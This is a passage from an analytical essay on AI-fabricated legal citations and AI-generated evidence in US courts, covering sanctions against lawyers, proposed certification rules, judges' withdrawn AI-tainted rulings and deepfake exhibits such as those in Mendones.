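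A court's other main source of authority is its inherent power to control its own proceedings, which doesn't depend on any written rule. Judges can use it against abuses that no rule covers, but they must find bad faith or something equivalent. Manasco needed it because Rule 11 does not apply to discovery motions. The drafters of that exception expected the discovery rules to cover misconduct in such motions, but those rules don't address false statements of law. Alabama's ethics rule didn't clearly help, since it forbids only knowingly false statements, and none of the three lawyers knew the cases were fake.

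A third route is a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1927, which lets a judge charge lawyers for the extra costs they cause by multiplying proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously". Failla relied on it to let MacMull claim his fees, and Judge Ho used it in *LiveVideo* together with the court's inherent power.

Bad faith covers lying and also conscious avoidance, where people know that something is very probably true and take care not to find out. Failla found that Feldman knew his way of using AI would produce faulty citations, or knew that this was highly probable. The error rates that Liu and colleagues measured in ChatGPT's default models make this a fair inference. If a model supplied all 60 citations in a brief and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one invented case would be about 52% at the lowest rate they found and 98% at the newest model's rate.

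Manasco's finding against Cranford is harder to defend. Cranford did not know that anyone had used AI, and the citations came from his supervisor. Manasco held that signing without even a spot check showed enough indifference to the truth to count as bad faith. Cranford did fail in his duty, and in an ordinary motion Rule 11 would have applied to him. But if not checking a trusted colleague's work is bad faith, then so is almost any carelessness, and honest lawyers lose most of the protection that the higher standard was meant to give them.

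### Should the client lose the case?

Failla did not find that Affable knew what Feldman was doing, but Affable still lost because the Supreme Court held in *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962) that clients must accept the consequences of what their chosen lawyer does. The rule is sound because someone has to suffer for a lawyer's failures, and the opponent had no say in hiring him.

Affable's remedy is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) notes. That may be worth little, because Affable would normally have to prove that a competent lawyer would have got it a better result, which would mean litigating the trademark claims after all, in a second lawsuit. Unless Feldman's insurer paid, Affable would then have to collect from Feldman himself, who had already received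 a discount on MacMull's fees because of his limited means.

Default also gives up the accuracy that courts exist to provide, because the toy maker wins against Affable whether or not Affable did anything wrong. In *Johnson*, Manasco avoided this by removing the lawyers but leaving their client's defence intact. She paused the case for thirty days so that new lawyers could prepare. Changing lawyers was easy for the client, an Alabama official, because the state's Attorney General had others ready. It would be harder for a small company, but paying a new lawyer to start again is usually better than losing outright.

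Failla weighed five factors before entering default: bad faith, harm to the other parties, whether there was a pattern, whether the lawyer corrected the misconduct, and whether he was likely to repeat it. None of them concerns what the client knew. She wrote that she had considered lesser sanctions, but she did not explain why it would have been insufficient to remove Feldman, which would have stopped him from filing anything more in the case. She had warned in an order that Affable itself risked default, but a client normally receives such a warning through its lawyer, in this case Feldman. A judge could require proof that the client had received the warning personally, and then enter default only if the client kept the lawyer on.

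### Does it pay to skip the check?

A fine deters a lawyer who thinks only about money if the expected penalty is larger than the cost of checking the brief. Suppose that checking costs $300 of the lawyer's time, that 10% of unchecked briefs contain a fake case, and that courts catch half of those. A lawyer who skips the check then has a 5% chance of a penalty. With a fine of $2,500, the expected penalty is $125, so skipping the check saves $175 on average. The fine would have to exceed $6,000 for checking to be cheaper.

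All of these numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Fine at which checking pays |
|---|---|
| Starting case: $300 to check, 10% contain a fake, half caught | $6,000 |
| Courts catch only one in ten | $30,000 |
| 27% of unchecked briefs contain a fake | about $2,200 |
| The lawyer reads all 25 cases, at a cost of $1,700 | $34,000 |
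| The lawyer only looks up whether they exist, at a cost of $20 | $400 |

The last two rows matter most. Even a modest fine should persuade a lawyer to check citations with a lookup tool, which would expose most invented cases. An ordinary fine is too small to justify the time needed to read every case properly, so fines do much less to stop lawyers from citing real cases that a chatbot has misdescribed. Judges are also less likely to punish those errors.

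A lawyer who is caught can also lose clients and face disciplinary trouble. If that costs $20,000 on top of the $2,500 fine, the expected cost of skipping the check rises to $1,125, well above the $300 it saves. On these assumptions, almost every lawyer should already be checking. Some still don't, which suggests that they never make the calculation or badly misjudge the risk. A lawyer who believes that only one unchecked brief in a thousand contains a fake would find the check worthwhile only if the fine reached $600,000. Publicity may help such lawyers more than larger fines, but it did not help Reeves, whose firm had warned him in writing and who had a proper research database.

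People without lawyers have no law licence to lose and usually no professional reputation at stake. Many could not pay a large fine, and a judge who takes their means into account will reduce it. Checking citations is also harder for them. A court can still dismiss their case or restrict their future filings, but those threats only deter people who know that chatbots invent cases. Self-represented litigants account for 59% of the American entries in Charlotin's database, so the heavier penalties for lawyers do not apply to most of the recorded American cases.

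Catching more fakes would raise the expected penalty without raising the fine. Opposing lawyers are in the best position to catch them, but they do not always do it well. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the judge found eight places where a motion misquoted its authorities or relied on ones that did not fit, then waited to see how the opposing lawyers would respond. They flagged one false quotation. A single error is enough to expose a brief, so deterrence depends on how often someone notices at least one.

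The fee award in *Flycatcher* may give opponents a financial incentive to police AI-generated filings, according to National Law Review. Feldman argued that MacMull's investigation had been unnecessary, but Failla replied that it had saved her time and that courts increasingly depend on lawyers to report false citations. The incentive is limited, because MacMull had to do the work first, got less than he asked for, and still has to collect. An opponent of a self-represented litigant could do the same work and recover nothing.

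### Repeat offenders and rising counts

Some people carry on after a penalty or a warning, as Feldman and the plaintiff in *LiveVideo* did. The lawyer in *O'Shea v. Novak* (2025), a Florida case, admitted using AI without checking the results in each of eight related cases, and the federal court dismissed the case before it. These cases show that sanctions don't stop everybody, but they are weak evidence of the usual effect, because a lawyer who pays a $1,000 fine and checks every citation from then on won't be the subject of a second decision.

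Manasco's argument from the number of cases has a similar weakness. The count depends on how many people draft with AI, how many of them don't check the citations, how often the model invents something, and how often a court notices. Suppose four times as many lawyers use AI as a year earlier, and fear of sanctions halves the share who don't check. If nothing else changes, the number of fake citations still doubles, even though sanctions have prevented half of those that would have appeared without them. The count also lags, because a decision published today may punish a brief filed before the last well-known sanction. Feldman filed his first brief a month before *Johnson v. Dunn* came out and lost the case six months after it.

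Her point does count against one claim, that modest fines alone would quickly end the problem. To find out whether fines reduce it, a researcher would need to measure how the share of briefs with an invented case changed after a court's first heavy sanction, and compare that with the change over the same period in a court that had imposed none. That requires a random sample of filings, which the existing counts lack. Following the lawyers in Charlotin's database would answer a smaller question, how many of those penalized once are penalized again, and would take only their names and time.

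### Rules that require checking before filing

Some judges try to prevent fabricated citations with standing orders, which apply to every case they handle. One kind requires anyone who used AI to attach a certificate that names each tool, explains what it did and confirms that the filer has checked the result. Disclosure alone does little to prevent fabricated citations, because a person who found a case in an AI answer during an ordinary internet search may not realise there is anything to disclose. Careless users can also say nothing, so the requirement draws attention to the careful users who comply.

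Requiring filers to certify that they have checked their citations is more useful. It reminds them to check when they file, even if they have never heard of Rule 11. It also makes punishment easier, because a lawyer who certifies that she looked up every citation when she didn't has knowingly told the court something false. The judge no longer has to infer bad faith from carelessness.

When orders on AI differ from judge to judge, a lawyer who practises in several courts can easily miss one. The federal court for eastern Virginia has no standing orders on AI, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and Judge Leonie Brinkema said in June 2026 that its Alexandria division would not issue any. Judges there still give directions in individual cases, and the firm tells lawyers to expect sanctions for invented citations.

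A statewide rule avoids a patchwork of local requirements. In 2026, Florida's Supreme Court acted in case SC2026-0673 to make a signature on a court paper certify that the legal authorities in it exist and are accurate, and took comments until 11 August. *Conn. Court Rule Would Make Lawyers Verify All AI Citations* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that a Connecticut committee proposed requiring lawyers and self-represented litigants to verify AI citations, with possible penalties including loss of the case. That penalty would be harsh for a person who did not know that a chatbot could invent a case, unless judges kept it for people who had already been warned.

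The federal debate is about whether Rule 11 needs the same addition. Jonathon Moseley, in *Proposed Alteration to Rule 11 of Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, had already asked the rule-makers to amend it because of AI. In May 2026 Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, made a shorter proposal in *Rules Suggestion*. She asked them to add a fifth item to the four things that a person certifies by presenting a paper to the court: "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited." She hoped that this would prevent more standing orders from judges who see a gap in the rule.

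Rule 11 requires legal arguments to rest on existing law, but its current wording doesn't cover the citations themselves. The obvious objection to changing it is that judges have had no trouble deciding that a fake case is not existing law. A lawyer could still say, however, that existing law did support the argument. Butler Snow pointed out in *Johnson* that its lawyers' legal points were correct even though their cases were fake. Manasco refused to reduce the penalty for what she called pure luck, but she was not applying Rule 11. Barksdale's wording would remove the defence that the law was right, and it would tell people without lawyers, in words they can understand, what they have to check.

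The agenda papers for the federal civil rules committee's meeting on 21 October 2026 advised against the change. The U.S. Courts list of civil rules papers runs into November and includes the agenda book, but not the committee's decision. Even if the committee approved the change, it would usually take about three years to come into force, because an amendment must go through public comment, further committees, the Supreme Court and Congress.

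Barksdale's proposed fifth certification would not have applied to the motions in *Johnson*, because Rule 11 exempts discovery motions from all its certifications. To cover such motions, the committee would have to narrow the exemption or add a duty about legal authorities to the discovery rules.

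## Can invented law end up in a court's own decision?

Rule 11 and the standing orders on AI bind lawyers and litigants, but not the judge who decides the case. Invented law can reach the decision in two ways. A judge may adopt a party's false citation, often by signing an order that the winning side drafted. Or the judge's staff may use AI for research or drafting, and the court may issue the result without checking it.

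Few such cases are known. Judges account for at most 20 of the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's October 2026 list. Three cases with a detailed public record date from the summer of 2025.

### An order drafted by the winning side

Busy trial judges often ask the winning lawyer to draft the order. A lawyer who has relied on an invented case in a brief will probably cite it in the order too, though the judge is supposed to read and correct the draft before signing it.

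A Georgia trial court seems to have relied on invented cases in an order that Judge Watkins describes in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025). Sufyan Esaam divorced Nimat Shahid in 2022 after notifying her "by publication", which usually means a notice in a newspaper. In 2023, Shahid asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. His lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response that cited invented cases. The trial judge then refused Shahid's request in an order, apparently written by Lynch, that relied on two of them.

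Shahid caught the error and raised it when she asked the Georgia Court of Appeals to hear her case. Lynch filed a brief that did not address the error. Of its 15 citations, 11 were invented or irrelevant, and she used one of the invented cases to support a request for legal fees. On 30 June 2025 the appeals court cancelled the trial judge's order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allow. The appeals court does not hear evidence, so it made no finding about who or what had put the two cases into the order, and it could only speculate that Lynch had used AI.

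Shahid nearly lost because she had not supplied a transcript of the trial court's hearing. Without one, an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that the two non-existent cases rebutted that presumption. If the order had misapplied real cases instead, the appeals court might well have upheld it.

The Georgia Court of Appeals agreed on 18 July 2024 to hear the case (*Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam*, 2024), and the correction came more than eleven months later. Shahid had to pursue an appeal that the court was free to refuse, and she won only another chance to argue that she should have been told about the divorce, which was by then almost three years old.

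Eleven days after the ruling, Judge Schwall in Atlanta adopted a rule aimed at this problem. Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers the certification of citations in proposed orders as well as briefs, for everyone who appears before him. His colleague Judge Emadi issued an order in almost the same words in July 2026 (Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), which suggests that the court was still leaving the matter to individual judges a year later.

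### Unchecked drafts from the judge's staff

On the same day as the *Shahid* ruling, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss a suit by shareholders of CorMedix, a drug company they accused of lying about one of its products. Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for the company, wrote to him on 22 July about errors in the opinion, which ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* lists. The opinion misstated the outcomes of three cases, which had all gone against the shareholders. It also attributed several quotations to decisions that did not contain them, and attributed two quotations to CorMedix or its chief executive that nobody had accused them of making.

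Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. On 19 August he issued a new one, and according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* he again refused to dismiss the suit. CorMedix therefore waited fifty days for a sound ruling, but the outcome of its motion did not change.

On July 20th of that year, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary order that stopped the state from enforcing a law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. The state's lawyers complained that the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and mentioned four people who appeared nowhere in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. The order was in force for three days before Wingate replaced it.

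Neither judge publicly explained the errors at first. Wingate called his "clerical" in an order of 1 August. On 6 October Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether they or their staff had used AI. Both replied through the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against a chambers policy that he had until then only explained verbally. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents in the case.

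Both judges blamed human error more than AI. They said in their letters that the court had issued an early draft that skipped the usual review and "should have never been docketed". This may be true, but the two explanations are worded almost identically, so they are probably not independent accounts. Neither letter explains how an unreviewed draft became a federal court order.

Both judges also removed their flawed rulings from public view so that nobody would rely on them. Grassley (2025) wanted Neals to consider restoring the original to preserve the history of the case. He also complained that the August opinion never mentioned the withdrawn one. That was incorrect, because Neals quoted a footnote from the August opinion in which the court acknowledged that it had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". But the footnote, as Neals quoted it, does not mention false quotations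 or AI. Grassley's letter also contains a footnote that mistakenly names Wingate, rather than Neals, as the judge in the New Jersey case.

### What judges may do with AI

On 31 July 2025, eight days after both judges withdrew their rulings, the federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all its judges and staff. Neals, quoting the memorandum, said it was intended to permit "use of and experimentation with AI tools" while protecting the integrity and independence of the courts. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) gave Grassley more detail. The guidance cautions judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and recommends extreme caution when they use it on novel legal questions. It advises them to verify everything AI produces, for which they remain accountable, and to consider whether to disclose that they used it.

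None of this bans drafting opinions with AI. A judge who asks a program to summarise the history of a case, then checks the summary and decides the case herself, has not delegated the decision. Neals's letter also suggests that no national ban existed. He relied on his own prohibition and the law school's, and said his would apply until the Administrative Office issued formal, universal policies. If the July memorandum had prohibited what the intern did, he would surely have mentioned it. FedScoop, which covers government technology, reported that the guidance allows judges to use AI.

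The rules depend on the court, and often on the judge. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas told Law360 that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy (*As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, 2026). For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues sent a survey to 502 randomly chosen federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. About 62% of respondents had used an AI tool in their work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use. A third allowed their staff to use AI, a fifth formally prohibited it, and 24% had no official policy. These figures are rough, because judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, or those with something to hide less likely.

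The judges' comments show that a policy of "permitted" or "prohibited" can have exceptions. One judge who encouraged AI use still barred it from generating the text of orders. Another formally prohibited AI but let clerks use Westlaw's AI for research. A third wanted to use the AI in Lexis or Westlaw because "I can trust them to find real cases", but tests of such tools don't justify that much confidence. Fewer than four in ten judges recalled being offered any training by their court's administrators. Yet some judges are trying AI for new purposes, including jury instructions and the procedural histories that form part of many opinions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).

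Other court systems also put the responsibility on the judge. Canadian guidelines tell judges never to delegate their decision-making authority to AI, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary expanded its warnings about hallucinations in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). The New York State Unified Court System went beyond advice and set requirements for its workforce in its *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

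### How a false holding could spread

False law is harder to detect after a judge has adopted it. Neals's first opinion said that *Dang v. Amarin*, a 2024 decision, had applied a doctrine that lets courts assume a company knows about problems with its main products. But the judge in *Dang* had rejected the shareholders' arguments under that doctrine and dismissed their complaint. If a lawyer in another case cites Neals's opinion for this account of *Dang*, a citation lookup will confirm that both decisions exist, and a text search will confirm that Neals's opinion contains the statement. Only someone who reads *Dang* will find the mistake. If a second judge repeats it, later readers will think two courts agree.

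The first step of this happened within about three weeks, when lawyers for shareholders suing another drug company cited Neals's opinion as new support for their case. According to ABA Journal, opposing lawyers from the firm Cooley pointed out some of the errors, and the shareholders' lawyers said they would withdraw the citation. The case was apparently *In re Outlook Therapeutics*, also in New Jersey. In an excerpt published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Lichtman told Neals that the opinion's errors were already in dispute in that case. The opinion's spread may therefore have helped expose its errors, by giving a second set of lawyers a reason to read it sceptically.

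Neals's opinion is not known to have spread further. It is still only a fear that a later judge will rely on such a ruling to decide a case. The three flawed rulings all came from trial courts, so they did not bind any other judge. The same mistake in an appeals court's opinion would be more serious, because the opinion would be binding precedent even if the cases it cited in support were fake.

AI tools could spread a false holding through retrieval or training. A research tool that retrieves decisions from a database can find a flawed opinion as soon as it is added, then quote it accurately and link to it. This is a realistic danger, since Westlaw and Lexis briefly carried the searchable text of the fake *Varghese* opinion in 2023. Training would spread the error more slowly. One bad opinion among millions will have little effect on what a model learns, but dozens of later opinions that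 repeat it could have more. The database's publisher can delete or label the opinion, but a model already trained on it is much harder to correct.

An error is more likely to survive when fewer readers check the original source. Suppose that five people in turn rely on a false holding, and each has a 20% chance of looking up the decision it supposedly came from. The chance that none of them catches the error is 33%. If a judge's endorsement makes readers less suspicious, so that each has only a 5% chance of checking, that figure rises to 77%.

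Looking up the citations before signing would have exposed both fake cases in the *Shahid* order. It would have missed most of the errors in the CorMedix opinion, because *Dang* and most of the other cases were real. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and has all cited cases printed and attached to it, which would help if someone reads them. But the printouts would not have revealed the four people named in his order who had no connection to the case. A clerk would have had to compare the draft with the case file to catch those errors. In ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*, Judge Goddard recommends using AI to look for hallucinated cases before an order goes out, as she and her clerks do.

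Once a flawed ruling is public, a prominent warning is better than removal. People who have already downloaded or cited the ruling need to know what was wrong with it. Removal also does not get rid of the copies, and both withdrawn rulings survive as exhibits the parties filed. Westlaw and Lexis could extend their existing hallucination warnings to rulings that themselves contain invented law.

### Are errors in judgments worse than errors in briefs?

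Grassley argued that federal judges should meet a higher standard than the lawyers before them because judges' rulings bind people. An opponent can answer a false citation in a brief, and the judge can reject it. Once the citation is in a judgment, it carries the court's authority, and if the judge's staff introduced it, the parties may have had no chance to challenge it before it helped decide their case.

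He also had a point about fairness. Neals and Wingate explained that a junior person had used AI and nobody had checked the work. Lawyers often give the same explanation, and judges punish them anyway, as Judge Manasco did in *Johnson v. Dunn* the same week Neals and Wingate withdrew their rulings. The two judges also didn't make the prompt admission that Judge Castel had wanted in *Mata*. They withdrew their rulings quickly but took about three months to confirm publicly that AI was involved, and did so only after a senator asked.

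The reply is that these errors came to light and the courts corrected them. The losing side has a strong reason to read a judgment closely, and it can appeal or write to the judge to get errors corrected. Both federal judges corrected their rulings within weeks, and the press and the Senate then made them explain the mistakes. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Grassley himself commended them for admitting their mistakes but still asked for permanent rules.

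This is a good defence of how courts handled the errors that somebody noticed, but it offers little reassurance about the rest, because unnoticed errors would not appear in these accounts. CorMedix was represented by a large law firm and Mississippi by its attorney general. Many people who lose in state courts have no lawyer, and some never appear, as happened in Shahid's original divorce. If a judge signs the winner's proposed order in such a case, the loser may not read it until much later, if ever, so a clerk who looks up the citations before the judge signs may be the only person who ever checks them.

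## How much AI-generated evidence has reached the courts?

Nobody has a count of synthetic evidence comparable to Charlotin's list of invented citations. A clerk can look up a cited case in seconds but has no similar way to check whether a video shows a real event. The best available figure measures how often litigants complain about deepfakes.

That figure comes from a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the US federal courts. The survey appears in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which was considering a rule on deepfakes and wanted to know whether judges needed one. On 15 January 2026 the Center invited every federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judge to take part, along with the judges of two specialised trial courts. By the end of the month, 931 (45%) had replied.

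The main question was whether any litigant had challenged a video, photograph or audio item as a deepfake. Of the 929 judges who answered it, 15 said yes. Ten of the 15 had seen one such challenge during 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four. That makes 24 to 28 challenges in two years. If the judges who did not reply saw challenges at the same rate, the total for all the judges surveyed would be 53 to 62. That estimate is probably too high, because a judge who has dealt with a deepfake claim has more reason to answer a survey about them.

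Most of the challenges seem to have come in civil cases. Of the 13 district and magistrate judges who had seen one, nine had seen them only in civil cases, two only in criminal cases and two in both.

The Center's researchers asked the 15 judges which cases they had in mind and could trace four, none of which led to a ruling that an exhibit was a deepfake. In one, the expert report challenging a video arrived too late, so the judge never decided whether the video was fake. Another was a dispute over a zoomed-in clip from a video that the court had already admitted. The third was *United States v. Hernandez*, which involved false evidence but no courtroom dispute about it. In the fourth, the researchers found no sign of any argument about evidence on the docket.

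The survey also asked about changing the rules. Five of the 15 judges who had met a challenge (33%) wanted an amendment, compared with 487 of the 889 others who answered (55%). Fifteen answers are too few to show that judges worry less once they have seen the problem, since three more votes for an amendment would have brought the two groups roughly level.

Judges without experience also expected to be stricter with challengers than experienced judges had been. About 82% would demand some initial reason or evidence before looking into a claim of fakery, while only 8 of the 17 judges who described what they had done had demanded any. (The 17 include two who skipped the main question.) When the stricter judges explained what they would want, 42% mentioned minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, 35% would accept a reasoned argument, and only 3% would insist on an expert.

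### A fake witness in California

In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, which Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* describes as a housing dispute, a California court found that the plaintiffs had offered deepfakes. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, submitted videos, photographs and screenshots when they asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to decide the case in their favour without a trial.

Kolakowski suspected nine of the exhibits, according to Berman, who writes about electronic evidence and quotes her order at length. Two were videos purportedly of a witness, Geri Haas, in which the face barely moved and the footage looped. Another exhibit, apparently genuine, showed the real Haas. At a hearing in June 2025, one of the plaintiffs, Maridol Mendones, said that some of the people in the suspect exhibits were dead or that she could not reach them.

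On 11 July Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to explain themselves under oath, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025). According to Mondaq's *Altered States Of Evidence*, she also wanted the metadata (the information a device stores about a file) and told the people who had made or appeared in the images to come to court.

She then compared the videos of Haas. The woman in the suspect pair had a different accent and different gestures, and her mouth did not match her words. Kolakowski ruled that both videos were deepfakes. She also found signs of tampering elsewhere. In a picture supposedly from a doorbell camera, a man in colour stood against a black-and-white background. The plaintiffs attributed two screenshots to different messaging services, but the menus looked the same. The metadata included a copyright claim, which metadata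 does not typically contain.

One of Kolakowski's arguments is weaker than the rest. Mendones admitted that someone had used AI on the videos but blamed Haas, who she said had supplied them. Kolakowski did not believe her, because the metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus, a model too old to run Apple's AI features. But Haas, or anyone else, could have made the video with another company's software and put it on any phone, and Kolakowski suspected that someone had edited the metadata. The comparison with the genuine video is much better evidence that the two were fake, though it does not show who made them.

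On 9 September 2025 Kolakowski dismissed the case permanently. She thought a fine would be too lenient and a referral for prosecution too severe. She also considered excluding the fake exhibits and letting the case continue, but feared that she or the opposing side would miss other fakes. She wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine the other suspect exhibits, so nobody established how many were false.

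*Mendones* shows that people will offer AI-made testimony to a court and that an attentive judge can catch a bad fake, at least when there is a genuine video of the same person for comparison. It is a poor guide to what happens with good fakes. In *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, an article for the National Center for State Courts, Heaton, Cleary and Navin call the *Mendones* video "incredibly primitive" by current standards. They also published a more convincing version made with a popular consumer AI model.

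### An innocent person indicted in Texas

*Hernandez* is the most serious case the federal survey found. An informant gave the US government false audiovisual evidence, and prosecutors obtained an indictment against an innocent person. They later asked the court to dismiss that case and gave no reason. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and the details came out in open court only at the sentencing hearing in January 2026.

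The Center's memorandum does not mention AI in its account of the case. The informant may have used it, or may have staged a scene or edited a real recording by hand, so *Hernandez* can't be counted as a case of AI-generated evidence. It does prove that false audiovisual evidence can go undetected by prosecutors and lead to a criminal case, and that the court file may not show this afterwards. The innocent person's file would show only that the government had dropped the charges.

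A Florida case that Heaton and colleagues describe is similarly uncertain. A woman spent two days in jail for violating a protective order after her former boyfriend allegedly used AI to fabricate text messages from her. Prosecutors took eight months to drop the charges. If the messages were fake, they clearly harmed her, but it is unclear whether AI was involved, because a person can fake a text message with an ordinary image editor. A screenshot may be the main evidence in a dispute between partners, and as this case shows, it can put someone in jail long before a trial.

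### AI material that nobody hid

Some AI-generated material has reached courts openly. After a man named Horcasitas killed Christopher Pelkey, Pelkey's sister created an AI avatar of her brother to speak at the sentencing. According to Popular Science, the judge imposed 10.5 years for manslaughter and said the video had partly influenced him. *Court Orders Man to Be Resentenced* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that by early October 2026 an appeals court had ordered a new sentencing hearing. The court objected to the video's "undue emotional weight" (quoted in Gault, *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, 2026).

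The Pelkey avatar affected a prison sentence even though the judge knew that Pelkey had never spoken the words, so a label saying "made with AI" would not have prevented this. The avatar is not synthetic evidence in the usual sense, because nobody was trying to deceive the judge and it was not offered as proof of a fact.

### What the survey and the case lists miss

In February 2026 the barrister Matthew Lee started an international list of court cases that involve deepfakes. It had eleven entries at launch, and he knew of others to add (Lee, 2026, *Introducing the AI Deepfake Database*). Charlotin's list of invented citations was already many times longer. In Canada, where courts have often flagged invented cases, there was no known reported decision about a party offering a deepfake as evidence, according to Mondaq.

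The survey and these lists probably understate the number of fakes. The survey asked only about challenges by litigants, so it missed fakes that nobody recognised. In *Mendones* the judge raised her own suspicions, and a federal judge who did the same could truthfully have answered no unless the opposing side had also objected. The question also covered only images, video and audio, which leaves out forged contracts, invoices and medical letters.

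Many disputes also end before a judge has to rule. Suppose the homeowner in the roof case uses an image generator to add hail damage to a photograph. If the insurer believes the photograph, it pays. If its adjuster spots the fake, it refuses, and she may drop the claim. No judge hears about the fake if she is paid or drops the claim. Two judges in the survey said that doubts about an item's authenticity had never led to a dispute they had to decide.

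Published decisions have the same weakness. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of 559 federal opinions involving AI, found a mismatch between documented AI incidents and the harms that appear in the opinions. The study covers AI disputes of every kind, not just false evidence, but it suggests that court opinions are not a complete record of what goes wrong.

The Center did not survey state judges, who handle divorces, evictions and applications for protective orders. Heaton and colleagues think AI-generated evidence is mainly a problem where parties represent themselves, which is common in such cases. *Mendones* and the Florida arrest both happened in state systems. The survey also counts challenges only to the end of 2025, and the tools for making fakes have improved since.

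The count of challenges can also be too high, because a person can call a genuine recording fake. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, in which a defendant in Iowa suggested that a video of him sexually abusing a sleeping woman might be a deepfake. The woman had recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on his hand, and he had no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video. The state's supreme court upheld his conviction. A survey like the Center's would still have counted his challenge.

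The survey provides little basis for estimating how many fakes came before these judges. If half of the roughly 26 challenges concerned actual fakes, then 13 fakes were challenged, and the total depends on how often opponents challenge a fake.

| Share of fakes that opponents challenge | Fakes before the judges who replied, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|
| All | 13 |
| One in ten | 130 |
| One in a hundred | 1,300 |

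The survey offers no way to choose between these rows.

### Fakes may really be rare

Mondaq argues that the lack of recent cases may mean that people are making fakes with better technology and not getting caught. That is possible, but it could also mean that there were no fakes, and there are good reasons to expect few.

Heaton and colleagues know of no confirmed case in which a lawyer knowingly submitted AI-generated evidence, although courts have caught lawyers with false citations hundreds of times. Detection must account for part of that difference, but intent probably explains a good deal of it. A lawyer can file an invented citation by accident, as most of those caught claim to have done, but it is much harder to commission a false video of a witness by accident. Anyone who knowingly offers such a video risks prosecution as well as losing the case, and the Texas informant was convicted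 of a crime. A lawyer would also risk a career to win one client's dispute.

A dishonest litigant can also lie on the witness stand, which is easier than faking a recording and leaves no file for an expert to examine. A fake recording is more persuasive than his word alone, but it commits him to details that the other side can check, such as the place, time and device.

Courts caught forgeries this way before generative AI. In *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, which Berman compares with *Mendones*, a plaintiff offered an image of a harassing text message that she said had appeared on her iPhone 5. The defence's expert showed that the phone's software could not have displayed the emoji in it. Many checks need no expert. Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer scientist, suggests in an article from Thomson Reuters that judges ask whether the original file or device is missing, and whether the explanation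 for its absence is implausibly complicated. Judge Erica Yew of California advises them to consider the witness's credibility and to order people to appear in person if necessary.

These checks work, but they can take years and a lot of money. In a 2019 lawsuit against Los Angeles, a forensic examiner reviewed the records of 144 clean-up operations. According to *Garcia Case 2026.02.11 Order Granting Sanctions* (2026), evidence problems affected more than 90% of them, and most involved documents that someone had altered or fabricated after the city knew about the suit. The order does not attribute any of this to AI. The plaintiffs exposed the forgeries because they could obtain the city's files and have an examiner go through them, and the court imposed sanctions in the suit's seventh year. Few people in a dispute over a deposit or a protective order could do the same.

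Cross-checking also requires a trustworthy source to check against. Heaton and colleagues report that Yew worries about someone taking a forged vehicle title to a county clerk, who enters it in the official records without noticing the forgery. The forger can then obtain a certified copy, which a court would normally accept as genuine. Matthewman points out in *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* that fabricated evidence is an old problem for judges, but he thinks AI has made it significantly harder to expose.

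Challenges to recordings as deepfakes appear to have been rare in federal courts up to the end of 2025. Knowing use of deepfakes is also probably much less common than careless use of invented citations. Neither point is much help in judging state court cases where both sides lack lawyers and offer evidence from their phones.

Researchers could learn more about those courtrooms by studying evidence they can verify without judging how it looks. Text messages would be a good place to start, because a genuine message normally leaves traces on two phones and often in a phone company's logs. With permission from the courts and the parties, a researcher could draw a random sample of closed protective-order cases and compare the screenshots in the files with those records. Some people will have deleted messages or replaced their phones, so the study could only estimate a range for the share of screenshots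 that were forged. That estimate would include forgeries made without AI, but it would also cover fakes that nobody challenged, which the judges' survey could not.

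## Can judges, jurors and forensic tools recognise a fake recording?

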